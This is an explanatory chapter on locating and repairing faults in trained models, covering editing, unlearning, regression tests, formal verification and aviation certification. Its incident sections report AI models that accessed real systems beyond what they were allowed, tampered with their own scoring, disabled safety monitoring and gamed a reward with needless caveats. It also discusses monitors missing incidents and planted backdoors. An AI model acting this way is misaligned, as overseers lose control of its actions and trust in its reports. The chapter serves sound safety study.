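Sometimes researchers know which data caused a fault but not why its effects spread so far. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The team used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broadly harmful behavior that resulted from narrow training.

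In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's activations (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and found that several features were more active after the harmful training than before it. The one with the strongest effect on the model's behaviour responded to the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the team called it a "toxic persona" feature.

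Researchers tested this interpretation by changing the models' activations. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations led to harmful answers, and subtracting it from the altered model's activations reduced them. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would misbehave. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour, even when those examples covered a different subject from the harmful ones.

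The feature plausibly explains why the effects spread. The model had probably learned to represent such characters from its original training text. Making that representation more active may be an easier way to fit thousands of bad examples than learning a separate rule about code, and this change affects answers on every subject.

This is one of the best examples of locating a fault inside a large model, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had the model from before and after the change, knew which data had made the difference, and had an autoencoder that happened to contain a suitable feature. An engineer who starts with only a complaint about flattering answers has a much harder search.

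### Incident investigations in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It attributed the incidents instead to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

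The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on despite plenty of evidence that the systems were real. The investigators showed separate copies of one model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the preceding text changed how it interpreted it.

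The team also edited the record of the run and restarted the model partway through. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its input, but 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity followed. The experiment identified a condition that makes the fault more likely, which engineers can test for in other models. Other tools, including natural language autoencoders, offered only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

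Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. Examples of it appeared in records of the models' training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Anthropic partly repaired the fault anyway by training the models further on tasks designed to teach good conduct.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment that tested one possible cause. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in artificial environments that score its work automatically, and some of these environments give high scores for cheating. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such flawed environments. In simulations, it attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models misbehaved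 less. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause such behaviour, but it does not prove that they caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not believe they were the only cause.

After agents running on its models weakened internal safety monitoring, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and suggested "benign" over-persistence as one possibility (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Engineers can use terms such as "over-persistence" and "biased reasoning" to decide what to test for, but not to identify which part of a model to change.

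### Repairs that need no location

Engineers can often repair a model without knowing where the fault is. They have five main options, and the last two try to change something specific.

| Repair | What engineers change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | They return to an earlier set of parameters | It also removes improvements, and the earlier version may have the same fault |
| Retraining | They train again with different data or rewards | It can be expensive and may introduce new faults |
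| Output filter | They add a separate program that blocks bad outputs | The model keeps the fault, and the filter can miss it |
| Direct editing | They calculate new values for selected weights | The edit may affect unrelated answers |
| Unlearning | They adjust the parameters to remove unwanted knowledge | The knowledge may still be there |

OpenAI first responded to the flattering version of GPT-4o by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It made the change late on a Sunday, two days after completing the release, and started a full rollback the next day. OpenAI reports that the rollback took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also announced longer-term changes to training and system prompts to discourage flattery.

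Developers can also roll a model back during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had no reviewer. It was also adding needless caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared and altered the training environments.

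Programmers do something similar when they search old versions of a program for the change that introduced a bug. If they have 64 versions in order, they can test the middle one, discard half and repeat, which takes six tests. The method is less precise for a model because a fault may develop gradually, and one test may not be enough to tell whether it is present. The search also identifies only the stage of training at which the fault appeared, whereas in an ordinary program it usually ends at a few changed lines that a programmer can read.

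Retraining can remove the cause of a fault, as it did for Pomerleau, but someone has to guess the cause well enough to choose the right data. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It put the flagged ones back into use only after fixing them. Automated checks had already flagged some of the flawed environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

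Filters are often the quickest option. After the incidents, Anthropic added one that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test environment before the action runs. But filters can fail for reasons related to the original fault. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. The company's newer real-time filters caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

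### Editing a single fact

In the readable model of pneumonia risk, a doctor could set the misleading term for asthma to zero. Model editing is an attempt to make a similarly precise change to a network. Researchers usually test it on facts, because answers to factual questions are easy to check.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that first looks for where a language model stores a fact. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researchers add noise to the network's input for "Eiffel Tower", which might reduce this probability to 0.1. They then restore one internal activation to its original value. If the probability recovers to 0.6, that activation must carry much of the information. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to neuron layers near the middle of the network, at the last token of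 the subject's name.

ROME then treats the output weights of one such layer as a memory. If *k* is the list of activations that stands for the Eiffel Tower and *W* is the table of weights, *Wk* is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the layer produce a new list *v*, which leads to "Rome", an engineer can use

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. This formula is simplified; the full version also accounts for which other inputs are common, so that the edit changes their outputs less.

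In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues checked whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. For many facts, they compared the strength of the causal tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit there. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had shown little sign of the fact. The researchers also tried several other kinds of edit. Tracing helped predict success for one of them, but even there, which layer was edited was a far better predictor.

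If the carousel program receives a wrong value for `slot`, a programmer can get the right output by correcting the value or by adding a constant to the result. Adding the constant fixes that case but leaves the cause in place. Similarly, edits in many of a network's layers can override what earlier layers produced. The finding shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that an engineer has found where the model stores a fact, though causal tracing may still be right about where information passes.

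Later work suggests that localisation is more useful for repair when it explains the mechanism than when it only measures which parts affect the output. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues compared edits to parts that causal methods had selected for their effect on the output with edits to parts that retrieve facts about a subject. The edits to the fact-retrieving parts worked better when the researchers rephrased the question, had fewer side effects and were harder to undo with further training.

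An edit also has to change the model's answers about related facts. If an engineer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should give different answers about which country the tower is in and which river is nearby. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to update such related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. When Akshat Gupta and colleagues edited one fact after another in 2024, models gradually lost earlier edits and became worse at other tasks, then suddenly lost most of their abilities.

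### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning targets more than editing does, such as one person's private data or a whole field of hazardous knowledge. The most reliable method is to train a new model without the unwanted data. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing the amount of retraining by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one example means repeating about a twentieth of the training. But each model learns from less data, so this method does not suit large language models.

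Most methods for language models instead adjust the finished parameters. A simple version minimises

*L*(keep) − λ*L*(forget)

where the first term is the loss on text that the model should still handle well, the second is the loss on text it should forget, and λ sets how strongly to favour forgetting. A model can satisfy this formula by no longer answering questions about the unwanted subject. It does not have to lose the knowledge behind the answers.

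In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested models from which a well-known unlearning method was supposed to have removed hazardous knowledge. Further training on ten unrelated examples recovered most of that knowledge. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the parameters of unlearned models to lower precision, as people often do to save memory. With unlearning methods that were also designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% when each parameter was rounded to four bits. Rounding adds no knowledge, so the unwanted knowledge must have remained in the parameters.

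Shone and Dunlap's neuron-level check, from November 2026, also suggests that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide knowledge instead of removing it. An engineer who relied only on a model's answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Hiding knowledge may be enough if people can reach a model only through a company's website, where filters add protection. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, since anyone can train it further. The alternative is to remove hazardous text from the data before training starts. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training intended to restore the missing knowledge. The models could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Removing text before training also cannot repair a model that people already use.

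### Why a small change has distant effects

The editing formula shows one reason why repairs spread. If another input produces the activations *q*, the edit changes the layer's output for that input by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *q*)/(*k* · *k*)

where *k* · *q* is the sum of the products of matching entries. The change is zero only if *k* and *q* are perpendicular. Suppose they are two of the three directions that share a plane at 120° to one another, so that *k* = (1, 0) and *q* = (−0.5, 0.866). An edit that raises one number in the output by 4 for *k* then lowers it by 2 for *q*, even if the two inputs concern unrelated subjects.

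Retraining can also change weights that nobody intended to change. In 2014, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this the principle "changing anything changes everything". For example, a loan model might add income and savings with a weight of 1 each, for applicants whose savings always equal half their income. If the bank removes savings and retrains the model, the weight for income rises to 1.5. Sculley and colleagues apply the principle to training settings and data selection as well as to inputs.

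A change to one part of an ordinary program can affect distant parts, as it can in a neural network, but programmers limit these effects by dividing programs into modules. If a change to a function leaves all its outputs the same, code that uses only those outputs will behave as before. Networks lack such boundaries, so engineers have to measure a repair's effects across many tasks.

### Regression tests

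A regression test repeats an old check after every change to make sure that what used to work still does. For ordinary code, the expected result is usually exact. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, noticed that Anthropic's published test for its compiler bug only printed the outputs. A proper regression test would compare them with the right answers and report a failure automatically.

A language model's test score is often an average over many tasks, and small losses are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model completes 80% of its test tasks. If engineers test the old and new versions on separate sets of 100 tasks, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Reducing this to 1.5 points takes about 1,400 tasks per version. Anthropic reports that an instruction limiting the length of Claude's answers passed several weeks of internal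 testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

A model's average accuracy can also rise while some users lose something they relied on. If an old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a new one gets 920, the new version may have fixed 60 cases and broken 40. Sijie Yan and colleagues, who studied this problem in image classifiers in 2021, call the broken cases "negative flips". Engineers can find them by comparing the two versions case by case, then decide whether any of the 40 matter more than the 60.

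Tests that compare versions will miss a fault if none of them measures the relevant behaviour. OpenAI's evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. The company has since added such a test and said it will block releases over problems of this kind even when other results look good.

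Anthropic likewise extended its tests after the cybersecurity incidents. None of its earlier tests had included a task with no permitted solution in a setting with some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. The new tests cover that combination, but Anthropic expects other gaps to remain.

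## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

Regression tests cover cases that engineers have thought of. A customer or regulator usually also wants to know how often the system will fail in other cases. Engineers can estimate this by testing the system on a random sample of cases, or they can try to prove that a certain kind of failure never happens.

### How much a clean record is worth

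Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and engineers test it on *n* inputs picked at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if the system passes all 3,000 tests, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.001. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 0.05.

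This is good enough for many products, but some aircraft and reactor controls are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

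Tests can sometimes run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli's formula implies that a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target if engineers can test it on ten inputs a second. Testing therefore looks more practical for a model that reads medical scans than for an autopilot, though it would still take over 400 million scans, and someone has to know the right answer for each.

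One of two shortcuts that Butler and Finelli examined is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years.

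The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. We have even less reason to expect networks trained on the same data to fail independently. For example, three networks trained on the photographs of tanks in sunshine and under cloud could easily all learn to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

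### Inputs that the tests did not represent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use, that each test is independent of the others, that the system stays the same, and that someone notices every failure. Retraining breaks the third assumption. It can change the model's answers on any input, so a clean record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

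Distribution shift breaks the first assumption. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on half of all foggy pictures and on no others. If one test picture in 10,000 shows fog, the failure rate in testing is one in 20,000, and 3,000 tests have an 86% chance of finding no failures. In a town where 5% of pictures show fog, the same detector fails on one picture in 40. The 3/*n* limit applies only to the original mix of pictures. Test scores may also be a poor guide to how real models handle unfamiliar inputs, as with the copies of ResNet-50 that did equally well on ordinary photographs but unequally on pixelated ones.

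An attacker can cause more errors by choosing the input. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers often mislabeled a picture after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A weighted sum shows why they can exist even when random noise does no harm. Suppose part of a network adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower the rest by 0.01. Every change then increases the sum, which rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

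Random tests would almost never hit on that pattern. An attacker needs only one failing input, so a low failure rate on random inputs gives little protection. To rule out such an attack, engineers have to consider every small change to the input at once.

### Searching all allowed inputs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a network's behavior. Engineers give a tool the network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have. The tool searches for a counterexample, an allowed input whose output lacks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every allowed input, including those nobody would have thought to test.

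A network with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the usual name for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

where both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1. An engineer wants to prove that *f* never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each part can take. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two neurons as if both could be 1 at once, which would require *x*₁ to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂.

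An exact method checks each combination of on and off neurons separately. If only the first is on, *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, *f* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. Both can be treated as on, or both as off, only when the inputs are equal, and then *f* is 0. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds.

Two neurons that can each be on or off give up to four cases, and *n* neurons give up to 2ⁿ. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a network has a counterexample is NP-complete in general. They showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a certain type into a network, so that finding a counterexample solves the puzzle. A tool that was fast on every network would therefore solve all those puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can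 do that.

Practical tools avoid most of the cases by using better bounds. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Replacing both neurons with this line gives

*f* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel here, and the proof needs no separate cases. Usually the lines give bounds that are too loose to complete the proof, so the best current tools split one neuron or one range of inputs into two cases, compute new bounds for each and repeat where necessary.

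### Advice for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table that took more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

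Engineers had tested an earlier form of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted guarantees for the encounters those simulations did not cover. Their tool, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then tries to correct the inconsistency, and splits the neuron into two cases only after several corrections fail. Their results for seven of the ten properties they tried show how much the difficulty varied.

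| Property | Result | Hours for the decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Holds for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Holds for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both hold for all 42 networks tested | 11 |
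| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Holds for the 1 network tested | 5 |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the 1 network tested | 11 |

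The last counterexample was a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also suggested, and the team planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rate "clear of conflict" badly even when the other aircraft is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the property.

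The proofs are also limited to the advice itself. To prove that the aircraft will not collide, engineers would also have to model how aircraft move and how well pilots or autopilots follow the advice. Katz and colleagues left that for later work. They also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee correct results.

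Even so, this is a strong result. The team proved that 42 networks never give one particular piece of dangerous advice anywhere in a region of encounters, which no number of simulations could have shown. They did this without knowing what any of the 300 neurons represented.

### The reach of the tools in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The competition still includes cases from ACAS Xu, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

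The tools' 94% success rate applies to a selected set of cases, not to all the questions engineers might ask. Participants proposed many of the cases and voted on which to include, and the proposers set the time limits. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Two of the transformers, which classify small images, have about 70,000 parameters each, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

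One set of verification cases contains six networks that classify small photographs, four of them into ten classes and two into 200, all trained to be easier to verify. One of the ten-class networks classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. A similar network, trained for larger changes, classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5% stay correct with changes of up to 8 steps. Each proof covers only one picture and small changes to it, so a new picture needs a new proof.

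The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one leading tool, one for the winner, and none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 cases. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check.

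Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. When an output lies very close to the limit set by a property, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network that runs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because the two rounded numbers differently.

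Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about a model's internal parts from a single input to all inputs near it, in models up to about the size of GPT-2. In a very small model, the method could distinguish two attention heads (parts of an attention layer) when the set of nearby inputs was built from paraphrases, but not when it allowed equal changes in every direction around a sentence. Other researchers are spreading the calculation over many processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), or looking for bounds on the probability of a bad output, as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). Such a bound is weaker than a proof for every input, and it applies only to the assumed distribution of inputs.

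### Properties that nobody can write down

Even faster tools could prove only properties that can be stated formally. "Directly ahead" was easy to state for ACAS Xu because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A pedestrian detector's input is a grid of pixels, so to prove that it finds every pedestrian, an engineer would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures contain one. That definition would itself be a perfect detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

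Engineers therefore usually prove instead that the model's answer doesn't change when they start from a picture that a person has labelled and alter its pixels slightly, for example by two brightness steps. This is useful against some attacks, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian in an unusual coat, whose picture differs from every labelled one by far more than that.

Another substitute uses a second network to generate the pictures. In one of the competition's sets, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. The tool then checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly for every combination of these inputs in a given range. The inputs have a meaning again, so the property is easy to state. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that these include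 the pictures a real camera would take.

Language raises the same problem. The competition includes a small network meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each question and many paraphrases of it into lists of 30 numbers. The tool searches for a proof that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all those lists. A paraphrase that nobody included may fall outside the box, and the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

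Honesty is even harder to define formally. A statement can be false without being dishonest, so the definition would have to refer to what the model represents as true. Applying it would require a reliable way to read the model's activations, and natural language autoencoders, one method of reading them, still invent details. An engineer can prove that a model never outputs a particular word, but that is much weaker than proving that it doesn't deceive anyone.

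### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Research on compact proofs found a connection between proof and understanding, although the ACAS Xu case might suggest that proof makes understanding unnecessary. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list, using proofs that relied on different amounts of knowledge about how the networks work.

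Suppose a network is meant to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. An engineer who doesn't know how the network works can prove it correct by running it on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. If the engineer knows that the network gives larger numbers more weight and then copies the number with the most weight, the proof can instead check that each possible largest number gets enough weight compared with each smaller number. That takes at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, plus a check of the copying step.

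The shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee because it has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 small leftover effects can each change a score by up to 0.01. In practice they mostly cancel, and the total change is about 0.1. The proof has to cover the case where they all push the score the same way and change it by 1, so it fails if the right answer leads by only 0.5. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle and suggests that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case.

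The method can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns the worst accuracy consistent with both. A wrong explanation can make the program return a low accuracy or take too long, but can't make it return a falsely high one. This test is stricter than asking whether a label sounds plausible. In another example of an explanation shortening a proof, Yip and colleagues derived a bound for the neurons in the pizza networks without running every input.

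So far the evidence comes from very small networks. Those in the 2024 paper had a single attention layer and no neuron layers, and the researchers knew the correct function in advance. They call their finding preliminary and say the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks. Still, because checking cases one by one quickly becomes impossible, the finding is a reason to think that proofs about large networks may depend on progress in explaining them.

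### Proofs about ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary software have long been possible but laborious. The best-known example is the operating-system kernel seL4, whose verification took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). For CompCert, a verified compiler, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight lines of proof for each line of code.

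Language models can make it cheaper to prove mathematically that software meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* reports that by late 2025 coding assistants could write proof scripts with guidance from a human expert, and it predicts full automation within years. A proof could show, for example, that a program for reading image files never crashes with a memory error, whatever file it receives.

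People can use proofs written by a language model without trusting the model. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again. People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they want, and Kleppmann expects this to become the hard part.

Proofs about code are easier than proofs about networks because they can follow the code's structure. The last line of the earlier carousel program returns a remainder after division by 113. A remainder always lies between 0 and 112, so the function can never return a slot that doesn't exist. This one-sentence proof covers infinitely many inputs, and other parts of the program can rely on it without repeating it. A programmer can also attach a statement to each function or loop and prove the statements one at a time. Nobody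 can do this for a network without first working out what its parts do.

The same methods apply to the code around a network. A verified program could multiply and add a network's parameters without error while the network still mistakes a shadow for a tumour. But ordinary code can limit what a network can do. If a network chooses how far the carousel turns, a few lines can reject any negative number before it reaches the motor. A proof about those lines holds whatever the network outputs, even after retraining. This works for limits people can state exactly, such as a maximum speed or a list of permitted files.

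### Flaws that no feasible search can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a buyer cannot always rely on computing power to reveal a flaw that the seller has hidden in a network. Such a flaw, called a backdoor, leaves the model's normal behaviour intact but lets anyone who holds a secret change its output by slightly altering the input.

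A dishonest trainer can produce a model that no feasible test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. One theorem proves this for any model when the buyer can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Another proves it for certain learning methods, even when the buyer has the architecture, the weights and the training data. A buyer with unlimited time could find the flaw, but any test that finishes in a reasonable time does barely better than guessing, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe.

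The second theorem covers only specific learning methods, so it does not show that every large network could hide such a flaw. It also requires a dishonest person to take part in the training, so it does not apply to faults that arise by accident, like the flattery in GPT-4o. A company that trains its own model and controls every step, including the random numbers, does not face this attack.

The theorem makes it risky for buyers to rely on inspection alone. If a verification tool runs out of time without finding a counterexample, a planted flaw may still be there. A completed proof, however, excludes every counterexample in the range it covers, planted or not. A buyer could therefore ask the seller for a proof that small changes to the inputs do not alter the network's answers. With present tools, the seller could provide such a proof only for fairly small networks, and usually only around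 particular inputs.

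## Certifying trained software in aircraft, medicine and European law

Manufacturers of aircraft and medical scanners can't wait for mathematical proofs about large networks before seeking approval. Regulators have long approved ordinary software without a complete proof, relying on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and tested it. Aviation has the most detailed rules of this kind. Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the European aviation standards organisation EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C.

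### From a possible accident to a line of code

Under DO-178C, a safety assessment of the aircraft's systems gives each piece of software a level from A to E based on what could happen if it failed. The level determines how much evidence the developers need. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out the tests for each level under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. DO-178C kept these rules.

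| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that need tests | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | High-level and low-level | Statements, decisions and single conditions |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | High-level and low-level | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | High-level and low-level | Statements |
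| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

The level also depends on the kind of aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a catastrophic failure leads to level A on a large passenger aircraft but may lead only to level C on many small ones.

Developers then write requirements and refine them until a programmer can turn each one into code. For example, spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift after touchdown so that the brakes can grip. A high-level requirement might be that the spoilers extend automatically on landing and never in the air. A low-level requirement might be that they extend only if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the landing gear carries weight (B) or the wheels are spinning fast (C). The code contains the condition `A and (B or C)`.

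Traceability means that documents link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. Engineers can use these links to find requirements that no code implements, and code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

None of this reveals a bad requirement. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a changing wind. One side of the landing gear touched down about nine seconds after the other, and the wheels at first slid on the water instead of spinning up. The conditions for extending the spoilers were not met, so the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had followed its specification, but investigators could read the specification and see which condition had not been met.

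### Four tests for three conditions

Tests based on requirements can miss parts of the code, because different programmers may implement the same requirement differently. Engineers therefore measure how much of the code the tests ran. For level A, they must also show that each condition independently affects the result, a rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

For the spoilers, four tests are enough:

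| Test | A: armed | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Running only tests 1 and 3 would produce both possible results, which is enough for level B, but it wouldn't show whether A or C affects the result.

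Testing every combination of *n* conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1. For three conditions, that is eight tests compared with at least four. Hayhurst and colleagues report on about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne units. More than 80% had a single condition, but two had at least 36. Testing all 69 billion combinations of 36 separate inputs would take 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

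Coverage is useful mainly because it exposes code that the requirements do not explain. Suppose a programmer added a switch M for factory tests and forgot to remove it, leaving `(A and (B or C)) or M`. With M off, all four tests pass, but they do not show that M affects the result, so coverage is incomplete and an engineer has to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that engineers should not complete the coverage by deriving a test from the code, because that test would only confirm that the code behaves as written.

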